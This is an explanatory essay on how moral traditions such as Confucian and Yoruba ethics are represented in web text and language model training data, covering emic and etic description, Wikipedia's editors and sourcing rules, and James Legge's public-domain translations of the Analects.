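# Outsiders' descriptions of moral traditions on the web and in language model training data

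## Practitioners' and outsiders' accounts of a moral tradition

A moral tradition is a body of ethical teaching and practice that a community hands down, such as Confucian, Islamic or Navajo ethics. Accounts of a tradition come both from practitioners, who live by it, and from outsiders, who don't, such as encyclopedia editors, anthropologists, reporters and missionary translators. Outsiders may be friendly, hostile or neutral, and their accounts are second-hand. Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write from huge collections of text, mostly from the web, that include both kinds of account. A model's training text can therefore contain many pages about a tradition but few by people who live by it. How much this matters depends first on how practitioners' and outsiders' accounts differ.

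Confucian families might well argue over whether a grown son may move his widowed mother into a care home. In one invented answer, an aunt tells her nephew that his mother will claim not to mind, and that he should not believe her. She adds that paying the fees is not enough, since people feed their dogs as well. He should have his mother at home until the new year, with his sister taking the weekends, and if she does move into the care home, he should visit every Sunday and leave his phone in the car. In a second invented answer, an encyclopedia entry might state that filial piety (*xiao*) is a central virtue of Confucian ethics, that it obliges children to respect and support their parents, that classical texts treat it as the root of other virtues, and that scholars disagree over whether institutional care is compatible with it.

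The aunt is talking to her nephew, whose mother she knows, and gives him reasons to do something this winter. The entry is for anybody, including readers who have no parent to house and no stake in the matter, so it explains why Confucians think as they do. The aunt may be taking sides in an old quarrel about what daughters owe compared with sons without mentioning it, while the entry describes a dispute among scholars and stays neutral. Her line about the dogs echoes a saying in the *Analects*, the collection of Confucius's conversations, though she may know it only as something her own mother used to say. An encyclopedist would cite the book and chapter, and then a professor. The aunt never defines filial piety, because her nephew grew up with it. Both answers could be accurate, though the entry has no room for the Sundays, the money, or who does the washing.

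### Emic and etic description

Anthropologists use the words "emic" and "etic" for something close to this contrast. The American linguist Kenneth Pike introduced them in the 1950s, shortening "phonemic" and "phonetic", and *Emic and etic* (Mostowlansky and Rota, 2020) traces their later history. Phonetics classifies the sounds of all human speech on a single scheme, while phonemics works out which differences in sound matter to the speakers of one language. English speakers, for example, hear *rip* and *lip* as different words but treat a Scottish and a London *r* in *great* as the same sound.

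Pike extended the idea to all behaviour. An etic description uses categories that the researcher chose beforehand to compare cultures. An emic description covers one culture at a time and uses the distinctions that its members, knowingly or not, treat as significant. Killing a fly is trivial in one place and has moral weight in another, but an etic description classifies it as the same act everywhere, so recording the difference requires emic descriptions. Pike wanted the two used together, like the paired pictures in a stereoscope, although he thought the emic description gave deeper insight into a particular culture.

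The anthropologist Marvin Harris adopted the terms emic and etic but reversed the preference. In 1976 he defined them by what the researcher does, using emic operations to find patterns in what goes on inside people's heads and etic operations to find patterns in their behaviour. In his best-known case, farmers in southern India said that they fed and treated all their calves alike. Statistics showed that male calves were much more likely to die, which the farmers attributed to males being weaker. Harris argued that the farmers were starving the males by pulling them away from their mothers' teats, because they had no use for male draught animals and Hinduism prohibited slaughtering cattle. If he was right, an outsider had found something that the farmers' own account left out, but learning what they thought they owed a calf would still require asking them.

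Mostowlansky and Rota distinguish emic from etic descriptions by "how, rather than by whom" the account comes about, a phrase they take from the scholar of religion Steven Sutcliffe. They reject the reading, common in writing on religion, of "emic" as "by an insider" and "etic" as "by an outsider". Both kinds of description are an analyst's work. An anthropologist can write an emic study of a faith she does not hold, and a believer trained in economics can write an etic one of his own congregation. A careful encyclopedia entry on what Confucians mean by *xiao* has an emic aim, though it is written second-hand. Anyone sorting training text therefore has to record whether a description is emic or etic separately from who wrote it.

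Pike also doubted that etic categories had any special standing. He thought scholars are shaped by the language around them, so their categories are simply the emic perspective of the scientific community. Harris replied that accepting this would mean giving up on a science of social life. The two debated the question in Phoenix in 1988 before about 600 anthropologists, without settling it. If Pike was right, the neutral tone of an encyclopedia is one community's way of talking and reflects that community's sense of what is worth mentioning.

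### Smith's test and the objections to it

In *Comparative Religion*, an essay from the late 1950s, the historian of religion Wilfred Cantwell Smith proposed that a statement about a religion is valid only if the religion's believers can acknowledge it. He held that his own writing about Islam as a living faith was valid only in so far as Muslims could say "amen" to it. He reasoned that a religion, in the sense he cared about, consists of what its doctrines and rites mean to its believers, so an account they cannot recognise describes something else.

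Smith knew that the test could easily be pushed too far, and he qualified it. It applies only to questions of meaning, because on matters of external fact a diligent outsider can find things that insiders do not know and may not want to accept. A statement that believers accept is not necessarily correct, since they will also accept flattery. For a given audience, an outsider may even state a faith better than its members can, and Smith reports that some Muslims privately said this of a book on Islam by the Christian scholar Kenneth Cragg. Because traditions change over time, believers can vouch only for the present state of their own. Smith adds in a footnote that the insider has final authority only for himself.

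That footnote greatly weakens the test. If each believer can certify only his own faith, nobody can certify a claim about what Confucians in general believe, so the test needs a rule for how many believers must agree, and which ones. Bruce Lincoln, a historian of religions at Chicago, raises this problem in *Theses on Method* (1996), a page or two of numbered propositions. He argues that scholars who defer to "the culture" usually end up deferring to its dominant fraction. They let texts by Brahmins define Hinduism, or let the statements of male elders stand for the religion of the Nuer, a people of South Sudan. Lincoln says a scholar who lets the people he studies set the terms in which he will understand them may be a good friend or advocate, but has stopped doing scholarship. He would ask the same questions of every religious text, and of scholars' own writing, starting with "Who speaks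 here?" and then asking about the audience, the interests at work and who gains if the text persuades.

The objection applies to the web as much as to fieldwork. The practitioners who publish most are likely to be clergy, institutions and enthusiasts, so their pages would not be a fair sample of the people who live by the tradition. The line between practitioner and outsider is also blurred. Converts, lapsed members and academics who practise a religion all write about religion, and Mostowlansky and Rota cite the editors George Chryssides and Stephen Gregg for the view that there is a range of positions between belonging and not belonging.

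Smith's attention to readers is the part of his argument that remains. He mentions Muslim complaints about the *Encyclopaedia of Islam*, a large work of European scholarship that began to appear in 1908. By his account, the protests made its editors realize for the first time that they had been producing it for Western European scholars as well as by them. Smith thought some of the resentment came from people who felt shut out of a conversation about their own affairs, and the complaint did not depend on factual errors. He sorted writing on religion by its pronouns, from an impersonal "it" through "we" discussing "they" to "we all" discussing "us". The difference between "we" and "they" is still the most convenient sign of whether a text describes a community from inside or outside. Authorship therefore changes what a text contains, but an outsider's text is not necessarily wrong, and in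 the case of the calves the outsider may have been better informed.

### How a language model gets its text

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text, before anyone trains it to act as an assistant. It starts with crawling, in which a program follows links and saves the pages it finds. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Organize the Web* that open projects typically take these pages from Common Crawl, a public archive.

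Developers then discard nearly all of the web text they have collected. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a current pipeline for a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The developers first block known malicious sites, then keep only pages in the languages they want, screen for prohibited content, remove near-identical copies, and finally use a quality filter, a program that rates pages, to select the ones the model will learn from. *From Data to Device* (2026), on a small German-first model, gives the losses at each step for one Common Crawl snapshot. The language filter left 19.2 million of 2.30 billion documents. Rules about individual lines and whole documents cut these to 3.7 million, screens for web addresses and profanity removed a few more, and the removal of duplicates roughly halved the remainder to 1.87 million. That is 0.08% of the snapshot, and about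 one in ten of the pages that had passed the language filter. Removing duplicates presumably also removes many copies of the prayers and scripture that believers copy from site to site.

Developers then mix the sources, deciding how much of each the model will see. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which documents a training run that outsiders can audit in full, uses a mix of about 450 billion tokens, some 80% of them from the web, and gives each source a share in proportion to its size. The run trains on 400 billion tokens, so it covers 89% of each source and repeats no document. Other developers repeat the sources they value. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists the raw tokens for every source, the number of passes through them (epochs), and the resulting effective tokens. Some sources get zero epochs, which means that the developers catalogued them but left them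 out of training. Documentation that lists a source therefore does not prove that the model learned anything from it.

The learning itself is prediction. In the *OPEN-1B* run the developers join the documents end to end with a marker between them and cut the stream into windows of 4,096 tokens. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and training adjusts the model so that the token which really does come next gets a higher probability. In symbols, training lowers the average loss

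L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t, the tokens before it in the window are the context, and N is the number of tokens. Every token has equal weight in this sum. Ten thousand words by an encyclopedist count for as much as ten thousand by an imam, and a source that the developers run through three times counts three times. The formula also has no term for the author. Unless developers add a label, the model has only the words themselves from which to pick up who is speaking.

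After pretraining, developers train the model to behave as an assistant, using example conversations and people's judgements of its answers. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) states the usual view that general competence in language comes mainly from pretraining, while the later stages refine particular abilities. This does not establish how much the later stages shape the way a model talks about someone's religion, or how much depends on the wording of the question, which can lead the model to adopt one voice from the training text over another.

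### Three quantities behind "well represented"

A developer who calls a tradition well represented in the training data could be counting the tokens about the tradition, the tokens its practitioners wrote, or only the practitioners' tokens that are kept for training. The first is the easiest to estimate. Wettig and colleagues sorted a cleaned Common Crawl sample of 200 billion tokens by topic and put 4.8% of it, or about 9.6 billion tokens, under Religion. This figure is only a rough guide to moral traditions because their scheme files philosophy under Literature, so pages on Confucian ethics could be in either category.

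Their labels are almost no help in identifying practitioners' tokens. The labels cover 24 formats as well as the 24 topics, but none of the formats records who is speaking about whom. A "Knowledge Article" has an objective and neutral style and comes from a moderated platform such as Wikipedia or from another reputable source. The label is therefore a fair sign of encyclopedic prose, but a practitioner may have written the article. A "Personal Blog" on Ramadan could be by a Muslim or by a tourist. A sermon transcript would presumably go under "Audio Transcript", along with podcasts and court hearings.

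A data pipeline changes practitioners' share of the text about a tradition when it removes their text and outsiders' text at different rates. Suppose, with invented figures, that the web holds 100 million tokens about a tradition and that practitioners wrote 40 million of them. If the pipeline keeps 5% of the practitioners' text and 15% of the outsiders', the training data contains 2 million tokens from practitioners and 9 million from outsiders, and the practitioners' share falls from 40% to 18%. If the two rates are swapped, their share rises to 67%. A developer who knows only the 100 million total can't tell whether the share rose or fell.

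*JoyAI-LLM Flash* uses only web pages that a classifier confidently identifies as English or Chinese. This excludes an Arabic sermon or a lesson in Navajo, whatever its merits, but can keep an English encyclopedia entry on either tradition. By contrast, Wettig and colleagues found that FineWeb-Edu, a filter that rates pages for educational value, raised the share of religion from 4.8% to 8.1%, although a topic share cannot show whether the increase came from practitioners' or outsiders' pages.

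A count of tokens "about" a tradition may also leave out practitioners' writing. The aunt's advice is about a mother, a sister and a winter, and never mentions Confucius or filial piety. If she had typed it into a family forum, a topic classifier would most likely have put it under "Social Life", the category for family and relationships.

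## English Wikipedia: who edits and which sources count

An encyclopedia article names its subject in the title, so a topic count will find it even if it misses the aunt's advice. On the web, the encyclopedia is usually Wikipedia, which volunteers write and almost anyone can edit. Language models learn from its text, and developers have also used it as their example of good writing when building quality filters. Practitioners can correct an article about their own tradition without permission, but very few people edit from some parts of the world. Editors must also support their claims with published sources, and many traditions have few of these.

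### Where the edits come from

*Digital Divisions of Labor and Informational Magnetism* (Graham, Straumann and Hogan, 2015) mapped where Wikipedia's edits come from and which places they concern. According to the University of Oxford's *Study maps how the world view is ‘shaped by Wikipedia editors’* (2015), the study examined about 708,000 articles that mention places, in 44 language editions, using data from Wikipedia's start in 2001 to February 2013. People in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Italy made nearly half of all the edits. The Netherlands had more editors than the whole of Africa.

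To produce such a map, researchers need two locations for every edit. The article's location comes from the coordinates that editors add to articles about towns, rivers or battlefields. The editor's location comes from their IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. At the time, Wikipedia displayed this address for people who edited without an account and kept it private for registered users. *Barriers to the Localness of Volunteered Geographic Information* (Sen, Ford and colleagues, 2015), a related study that Graham co-wrote, describes one way around this privacy restriction. A database that identifies the correct country 96 to 98% of the time matched the addresses behind three months of edits in 2014 to countries. The researchers then worked only with totals, such as the 20 edits that people in South Africa had made to Arabic Wikipedia's articles about places in Algeria.

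In the Oxford Internet Institute post *Visualising the locality of participation and voice on Wikipedia* (2014), published while his team was still working on its paper, Graham reported what share of the edits to articles about each region came from editors living there. The share was around 25% for sub-Saharan Africa, for Latin America, and for the Middle East and North Africa, about half for Asia, and around 75% for Europe, North America and Oceania. Twelve days later, the institute's *Digging deeper into the localness of participation in Sub-Saharan African Wikipedia content* (2014) put the share for sub-Saharan Africa lower, at 16%, and added that South Africa, Uganda, Mauritius, Rwanda and Zimbabwe raised even that figure. Editors in Egypt made 13% of the edits about Egypt and editors in the United States made 38%, according to the University of Sydney's *Who represents the Arab world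 online?* (2013).

Editors in sub-Saharan Africa mostly edited articles about their own region. Of their edits to articles about places, 67% stayed within sub-Saharan Africa, not far below the 73 to 80% for Europe, North America and Asia. But the Oxford Internet Institute's *Explaining locally-contributed content in Wikipedia about Sub-Saharan Africa* points out that they made so few edits that a modest number from abroad could outnumber them. The Middle East and North Africa had the further problem that fewer than half of the region's edits stayed there and a substantial share went to articles about North America (Oxford Internet Institute, 2015). Graham and colleagues call this pull "informational magnetism", in which places that already have many articles attract still more editing. They also found that people edit more where broadband is widespread, although the relationship isn't linear.

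More recent figures are sparse. In the last quarter of 2014, Africa contributed 1.3% of edits across all language editions, compared with 35.2% from Europe and 23.6% from North America, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *The geography of Wikipedia edits*. Africa's share had been below 1% a few years earlier. In August 2025 Anusha Alikhan, chief communications officer of the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, said that two per cent of editors are from Africa. SciDev.Net's *African science and tech ‘missing’ from Wikipedia* (2025) quotes her in a sentence that also says Wikipedia has 15 billion readers, nearly twice the world's population, which is a reason for some caution about the two per cent as well. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the older one is a share of edits and the newer one a share of editors, but both are far below Africa's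 share of the world's population, which is nearly a fifth.

Denny Gallery's *Mapping Wikipedia* attributes nearly half of English Wikipedia's editors to the United States and nearly 75% to the five largest contributing countries, all once part of the British Empire. The five may include a non-Western country, since Sen and colleagues note that Indians were the fourth most prolific group of editors, after Americans, Britons and Canadians. An article on Hindu ethics therefore probably has many more potential editors who practise the tradition than one on the ethics of a people in Chad.

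### From articles on places to articles on ethics

These studies leave out articles about moral ideals because such articles have no geographic coordinates. The people who edit them may differ from those who edit articles about places. They could include more academics, or more believers, since people with little interest in geography may still care a lot about what strangers read about their religion. The 16% figure therefore can't be used to estimate practitioners' share of an ethics article.

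An IP address also shows where an editor connected to the internet but not what they believe, so a Nigerian student in Leeds counts as European and a Dutch aid worker in Lagos counts as African. This matters most for traditions with large diasporas. In a 2018 update, the Oxford Internet Institute named India and China as countries whose emigrants actively write about them. Counting edits adds another distortion, because a corrected comma counts as much as a new paragraph, while a language model is trained on the text. If outsiders mostly tidied articles that local people had drafted, local people could have made a small share of the edits but written a large share of the text. The location data do support the weaker conclusion that Wikipedia has few editors in sub-Saharan Africa who could notice when an article misdescribes how their neighbours live.

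Distant editors can still draw on local writing. Sen and colleagues traced the publishers of 7.5 million web pages cited in Wikipedia articles, using a program that identified the publisher's country correctly 91% of the time. In 82% of 847 pairings of a country with a language edition, the local share was higher among sources than among editors. The most striking case was Iran in Arabic Wikipedia, where 73% of the sources were Iranian but only 9% of the edits came from Iran. Outside editors may therefore be passing on what insiders have published, where such publications exist.

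### How the sourcing rules work

Suppose a Yoruba elder in Ibadan, in south-western Nigeria, tells her grandson that a man who gives generously and then boasts about it has no character. The grandson wants to add this to an English Wikipedia article on Yoruba ethics. Two policies, verifiability and no original research, make this difficult. In an item about oral knowledge, Africa Is a Country (2011), a website on African politics and culture, identified both as core rules.

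Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires that readers be able to check a claim against a reliable published source. Reliability depends mainly on the publisher's reputation for checking facts. The grandson's memory of the conversation does not qualify, however accurate it is. His blog does not qualify either, because anyone can start one. The policy makes an exception for self-published work by recognised experts, but only if independent publishers have already published their work on the subject, which is true of few elders.

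The policy against original research would also keep him from using an interview with his grandmother, or from collecting a dozen proverbs and stating the principle behind them, because editors may not add facts or conclusions that no published source contains. The policy distinguishes primary sources, which are close to what they describe, such as scriptures, sermons and interviews, from secondary sources, which analyze such material later. Articles should rest mainly on secondary sources. Editors may use a published primary source to state plainly what it contains, but they need a secondary source for any interpretation. If the elder's pastor condemned boastful giving in a sermon and his church printed it, an editor could report that the pastor had condemned it, but would need a scholarly source to write that Yoruba ethics does.

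A tradition normally gets its own article only if reliable sources independent of it have covered it substantially, a condition that Wikipedians call notability. Under the neutrality policy, editors are supposed to give each view space roughly in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources. An interpretation of Yoruba ethics that three professors have discussed in print will therefore get more space than one that most Yoruba families take for granted but nobody has written down.

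Suppose that a visiting anthropologist hears the elder's remark and quotes it in a journal article. The grandson can then cite the article, and his grandmother's judgement enters Wikipedia under the anthropologist's name and with the anthropologist's explanation. The rules don't favour outsiders as such, since he could also cite a Yoruba philosopher who published the same remark. Outsiders have an advantage because journals, university presses and newspapers are unequally distributed, and the rules carry that inequality into the encyclopedia.

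Some of the numbers fit this account. Sen and colleagues found that the number of journal articles a country produces was the strongest predictor of whether Wikipedia articles about it cite its own publishers, ahead of national income and internet access. Each doubling in journal articles was correlated with 41% higher odds of a local source. They also cite an earlier study of 500 random citations in English Wikipedia, in which 80% of the publishers were in countries whose main language is English.

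The shortage of sources is also self-reinforcing. Graham and Hogan (2014) held workshops with active Wikipedians from the Middle East and North Africa and concluded in *Uneven Openness* that a lack of sources was holding back articles about the region, partly because its journalism lacked legitimacy. The Oxford Internet Institute notes that a story on Al Jazeera, the Qatari broadcaster, was once not enough to establish notability, but that this changed with its coverage of the Arab Spring in 2011. Editors can therefore revise their view of a publisher without any change to the policies. But Graham thought the site's rules themselves reinforced the existing order, according to *Calling all scientists!* (2015), an item in Wikipedia's own newspaper, the Signpost.

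### Sorting the references on omoluabi

The Yoruba call a person of good character an *omoluabi*. Such a person tells the truth, speaks with care, shows respect and works hard. Parents use the word when correcting children. For decades, scholars have written about this ideal and *iwa*, the character it depends on, so editors of an English Wikipedia article on it have plenty to cite. Three works illustrate what happens when someone sorts such references: Wande Abimbola's essay on gentle character in the verses of Ifá, the Yoruba system of divination (1975), Segun Gbadegesin's *African Philosophy* (1991) and Barry Hallen's *The Good, the Bad, and the Beautiful* (2000).

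| Work | Author | Place of publication | Main material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abimbola's essay | Yoruba scholar and Ifá priest | Ile-Ife, Nigeria | Verses that Ifá priests learn by heart |
| Gbadegesin's book | Yoruba philosopher | New York | His own analysis of Yoruba thought |
| Hallen's book | American philosopher who taught in Nigeria | Bloomington, Indiana | Conversations with Yoruba healers |

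Two of the three sources were published in the United States, and two have Yoruba authors. Gbadegesin's book has a Yoruba author and an American publisher, so a count of publishers' countries like the one Sen and colleagues made would class it as foreign. Hallen's is the only one with both an outside author and an outside publisher, yet it quotes at length people who live by the values it describes and who did not write books themselves. Neither the author's background nor the place of publication shows whether a source quotes practitioners, so anyone checking an article for second-hand accounts would have to open the sources and see who is speaking.

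The three works also differ in how easily an editor can use them. Wikipedia accepts books that are not online, but a volunteer in Ohio who wants to check a footnote will find an Indiana University Press title much sooner than a volume from Ile-Ife. Chimurenga Chronicle's *Where People are Knowledge* warns that when a source is offline and its publisher little known, other editors may question whether it exists. The Ifá priest's own essay is therefore the most open to challenge. These three works show how the rules sort sources, though a count of every footnote in the current article might give a different result. They contradict the simplest version of the complaint, that the rules leave Yoruba ethics entirely to foreigners. The rules readily accept Yoruba professors as sources, but not the people who taught them the word.

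Those people might do better in Yoruba Wikipedia, one of the largest of the 18 African-language editions that SciDev.Net mentions, but a developer who keeps only English and Chinese pages would discard that edition.

### The Oral Citations Project

In 2011 Achal Prabhala, a writer in Bangalore who sat on the Wikimedia Foundation's advisory board, tried to make spoken knowledge citable on Wikipedia. His Oral Citations Project, funded by the Foundation, worked in India and South Africa. Participants interviewed people who knew a subject at first hand, uploaded the recordings and cited them in articles as they would cite a book. The Centre for Internet and Society's *People are Knowledge*, by the New Delhi film-maker Priya Sen, is a documentary about the project.

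The subjects were things that many people know but hardly anyone has written about. A press report on the site of the Centre for Internet and Society gives the examples of marula beer from Limpopo in South Africa and *dabba kali*, a children's game from northern Kerala in India. Prabhala argued that books themselves rely on interviews, so if a folklorist's written summary of interviews with four brewers counts as a reliable source, recordings of the brewers should be at least as reliable. Readers could also check the recordings directly.

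The press took this as a challenge to more than Wikipedia. *When Knowledge Isn’t Written, Does It Still Count?*, an August 2011 newspaper article reproduced by the Centre for Internet and Society, describes critics who wanted to rethink the whole Western tradition of footnotes if Wikipedia was to keep growing. The objection under Wikipedia's rules is that when an editor chooses the brewers, interviews them and cites their answers, nobody independent has checked the material, whereas the folklorist at least needed a publisher to accept the work. The ban on original research is meant to prevent such unchecked citations.

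English Wikipedia has not adopted oral citations as a general class of source, and its policies still require sources to be published. But its guideline on reliable sources accepts audio and video recordings that a reputable organisation has broadcast or archived, so an elder's talk can qualify if it is held in a university sound archive, but not if it exists only on her grandson's phone. Even an archived talk would usually count as a primary source, which editors could cite for what she said but not for an interpretation of it. The Wikimedia movement's 2017 strategy adopted the broader goal of "knowledge equity", under which communities should be able to decide how others see them represented online, but the strategy does not change which sources editors may cite.

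Beer and games were also easier cases than moral beliefs. An article can describe both versions if two players explain the rules of *dabba kali* differently. But when two elders disagree about whether a daughter owes her parents as much as a son does, each recording is evidence of one elder's opinion, and somebody still has to judge how widely people share it.

### Why Wikipedia keeps the rules

In its own description, quoted in No Tech Magazine's *People Are Knowledge* (2012), the project acknowledges that printed works take time and care to produce, and that restricting citations to them "makes the enterprise workable". Wikipedia's editors are mostly strangers to one another, many use pseudonyms, and very few could judge a claim about Yoruba ethics on its merits, but they can look up a reference. Without that check, someone could invent a proverb and attribute it to a dead grandparent,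 and other editors would have no way to refute it. The check has become more useful now that language models can produce a plausible article in seconds.

Wikipedia's demand for independent sources matters more for religion and ethics than for most subjects, because movements have followers with spare time and strong reasons to present their own teaching as the tradition's. A guru's disciples could sincerely fill an article on Hindu ethics with his discourses, and one side of a dispute between two schools of Islamic law could do the same with its own views. The demand for independent sources keeps them from doing so on their word alone. It also excludes unsupported claims by hostile outsiders, such as a blogger's account of what Muslims secretly believe.

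Editors who accepted testimony would also have to decide whose testimony to accept, and Lincoln's objection to Smith applies to that choice. An encyclopedia that relied on elders' testimony might present the views of senior men as Yoruba ethics. Sen and colleagues, who measure how local Wikipedia is, say that researchers still need to test the common assumption that local information is good information.

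These reasons strongly support requiring some check on what editors add, but they give less support for using publication as that check. Publishers also print careless work, and editors can reject an insider's unsupported correction more easily than they can remove an outsider's error that appeared in a respectable journal. The elder's grandson can see that the anthropologist has misunderstood the remark about boasting. Under the rules, he may raise the error on the article's discussion page, but he needs a published source that identifies it before he can correct the article.

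Eugene Agbor Egbe, a Cameroonian engineer, told SciDev.Net that he had trained more than 1,000 engineers from five African countries to write for Wikipedia, mostly about African scientists and inventions. People like them could change where Wikipedia is edited within a few years, but a new editor in Ibadan who wants to write about *omoluabi* will still depend on what Nigerian universities, newspapers and archives have been able to publish.

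## Confucian classics online: James Legge's Victorian translations

Confucian ethics does not have the Yoruba elder's problem, because its practitioners have published for more than two thousand years. The *Analects* alone has many commentaries by people who tried to live by it, but nearly all of this writing is in Chinese. English readers who look for the *Analects* on a free website usually get the translation that James Legge, a Scottish missionary, first published in 1861. This is mostly because of copyright, which has a similar effect on the collections of free text that developers now assemble for training models.

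### A missionary and his Chinese collaborators

Legge (1815–1897) went to Asia for the London Missionary Society in 1839 and then lived in Hong Kong for nearly thirty years. He believed that missionaries had to understand what educated Chinese people had read, so he began translating the Confucian canon in 1841. He continued translating after he became Oxford's first professor of Chinese in 1876. His five-volume *Chinese Classics* (1861–1872) put the Chinese text, his English translation and long notes on the same page. Many websites copy his revised *Analects* of 1893.

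Legge was an outsider, but Wang Tao and Hong Rengan, who had both sat the imperial examinations, worked on the classics with him, and his notes quote Chinese commentators throughout. Wang and Hong had also converted to Christianity, so it is debatable whether they count as practitioners of Confucian ethics. Hong helped persuade Legge that *Shangdi*, the High Lord of the oldest classics, was the right Chinese name for the Christian God. Legge concluded that the term referred to a single God, and he translated it as "God". Missionaries translating into African languages had to make similar choices.

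Other missionaries criticised Legge for respecting Confucianism too much, and his respect grew. In 1861 he wrote that he could not regard Confucius as a great man, but in the 1893 edition he called Confucius a very great one.

### Why the free copies are Legge's

The Chinese Text Project, a free library of early Chinese writing, credits the English in its edition of *The Analects* to Legge and lists modern translations only as books to look up. Project Gutenberg has Legge's translation in two editions, one in English alone, *The Analects of Confucius (from the Chinese Classics)* (2002), and one with the Chinese, *The Chinese Classics* (2003). Wikisource, the Wikimedia Foundation's library of free texts, also has his translation, as does Chinese Notes' *The Analects of Confucius*, where readers can click on a Chinese word to look it up. The Matheson Trust's *Two Chapters from the Analects*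 mostly follows Legge, with occasional variants from later versions. Kyounghye Kwon's *The Analects*, an open textbook chapter on LibreTexts and Pressbooks, introduces Confucius to students and then presents Legge's 1893 text.

In many countries copyright lasts for 70 years after the author's death, so Legge's expired long ago. D. C. Lau, the Hong Kong scholar who translated the *Analects* for Penguin in 1979, died in 2010, so under that rule websites can't freely copy his translation until 2081. Some modern translators let people read their work for free. Eno (2015) posted *Analects of Confucius*, a translation with basic commentary for undergraduate teaching, and Patrick Moran did the same for selected passages in *論語 Lun Yu, the Analects of Confucius*. But letting people read a translation doesn't give them permission to republish it, and a site that wants to avoid the question can use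 Legge's.

Copyright only partly explains why these sites use Legge, because a translation by a Confucian who died in 1928 has also been out of copyright for decades. Gu Hongming, a Penang-born scholar who defended Confucianism in English, published his own *Analects* in Shanghai in 1898, partly because he thought Legge's knowledge of Chinese books was learned but dead. None of the sites above uses Gu's version for the pages described here. Gu left out the Chinese text and as many Chinese names as he could, and illustrated the sayings with quotations from Goethe. Legge's layout suits a bilingual website better because it numbers each passage and sets the Chinese beside it.

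### Analects 12.1 in four versions

In *Analects* 12.1 Yan Yuan, Confucius's favourite student, asks about *ren*. Confucius's answer begins with six characters, *ke ji fu li wei ren*, which mean roughly that to overcome (*ke*) the self (*ji*) and return to (*fu*) *li* is *ren*. *Li* first meant sacrificial ritual and came to include ceremonies, etiquette and the conduct appropriate to each relationship. *Ren* sounds the same as the word for a person, and in the *Analects* it means the best way of being a person.

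The Chinese Text Project prints Legge's English beside the Chinese: "To subdue one's self and return to propriety, is perfect virtue." When Yan Yuan asks for the steps, Confucius tells him not to look at, listen to, say or do anything contrary to propriety. Legge probably meant more than self-restraint and good manners, which is how this advice sounds to a reader today. Scottish moral philosophers such as Adam Smith used "propriety" for the moral fitness of an action, and Legge writes in his note on the passage that *li*, the word he translates as "propriety", does not mean ceremonies here.

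"Perfect virtue" describes *ren* as the highest state of an individual's character, without reference to other people. Legge also translates *ren* differently from passage to passage. At 12.22, another student asks about *ren* and Confucius answers that it is to love others. Here Legge translates the word as "benevolence", so someone who reads only the English cannot tell that the two students asked the same question.

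Lau writes "benevolence" in both places and "the rites" for *li*. In his version of 12.1, a person achieves benevolence by overcoming himself and returning to the observance of the rites, so concern for other people depends on keeping up particular forms, such as those for mourning a parent or receiving a guest. In their 1998 translation, the American philosophers Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont use "ritual propriety" for *li* and describe *ren* as becoming "authoritative" in one's conduct. They do not think the early Confucians believed in a private inner self that needed subduing. On their reading, people become worth following by how they carry out their roles as children, friends or officials.

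For some six centuries Chinese students learned Analects 12.1 with the commentary of Zhu Xi (1130–1200), the most influential Confucian commentator. Zhu explains *ren* as the complete virtue of the original mind, *ji* as the selfish desires of the body, and *li* as the ordered, visible form of heavenly principle. In his view, people already have the virtue but selfish desire spoils it, so he reads 12.1 as an instruction to clear the desire away. Legge's English is Victorian, but his interpretation owes a great deal to Zhu. His "perfect virtue" looks very much like Zhu's gloss, and he quotes Zhu in his notes. He adds his own claim that commentators who write this way acknowledge the fact about human nature that underlies the Christian doctrine of original sin.

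Other Confucians rejected Zhu's interpretation. Dai Zhen (1724–1777) pointed out that Confucius uses the same word, *ji*, a few lines later when he says that *ren* comes from oneself, and asked why it should mean selfish desires in one place and oneself in the other. He also doubted that Yan Yuan, of all people, still had selfish desires to conquer. A translator who follows Dai has a good Confucian reason to disagree with Legge, and so does one who follows Zhu but dislikes the word "propriety".

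The nephew whose mother may have to move into a care home would get different advice from each reading. From Legge's English, as people now hear it, he would learn to keep his temper and behave correctly. From Lau's, he would learn to observe the forms he owes her, such as having her at home for the new year, and from Ames and Rosemont's, to attend to how he carries out the role of a son. Zhu Xi would ask him whether he wants the care home for her sake or because he wants his evenings free.

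Many free copies lack the notes from which an English reader would learn about Zhu Xi. Project Gutenberg's 2002 file contains only the English translation. The Online Library of Liberty has an 1869 edition of Legge's *The Chinese Classics* with explanatory notes, so a web crawl can pick up both kinds of copy.

### Old books in the open training collections

In June 2025, three papers described very large text collections for developers who want to avoid copyright disputes. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) describes the out-of-copyright books that Google scanned at Harvard Library, initially released under a non-commercial licence. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) combines text from 30 sources, including books, court decisions, patents, wikis and computer code. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) is a multilingual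 collection, more than half of it in the public domain.

| Collection | Size | Age of the books | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional Books | 983,004 volumes, 242 billion tokens | About 60% from 1820–1920, 32% undated | 0.8% of tokens |
| Common Pile | 8 terabytes | Historical books from before 1929, plus recent open-access books | Developers filter for English |
| Common Corpus | 2.0 trillion tokens, 886 billion of them from books and newspapers | Many from the 18th and 19th centuries or earlier | 0.1% of tokens |

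The percentages for Institutional Books describe the whole scanned collection, but Cargnelutti and colleagues think the released part is largely similar. Of the volumes with a usable date, 89% come from 1820 to 1920, a period that covers nearly all of Legge's life, and only about 2% come from 1950 or later. Cargnelutti and colleagues warn users to expect colonial attitudes and some inaccurate information, and not to treat the books as a balanced account of any topic.

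Langlais and colleagues treat a historical text as free of copyright if its author died at least 70 years ago or, for American authors, if it was published at least 95 years ago. When they cannot identify the author, they use 1884 as the cut-off date. These rules apply equally to practitioners and outsiders. Applied to Chinese texts, they would allow works by Zhu Xi and Dai Zhen but exclude recent scholarship. The English texts they allow come from a period when missionaries, diplomats and European scholars wrote most of the books about Confucianism, so the tilt towards outsiders comes from combining old books with English.

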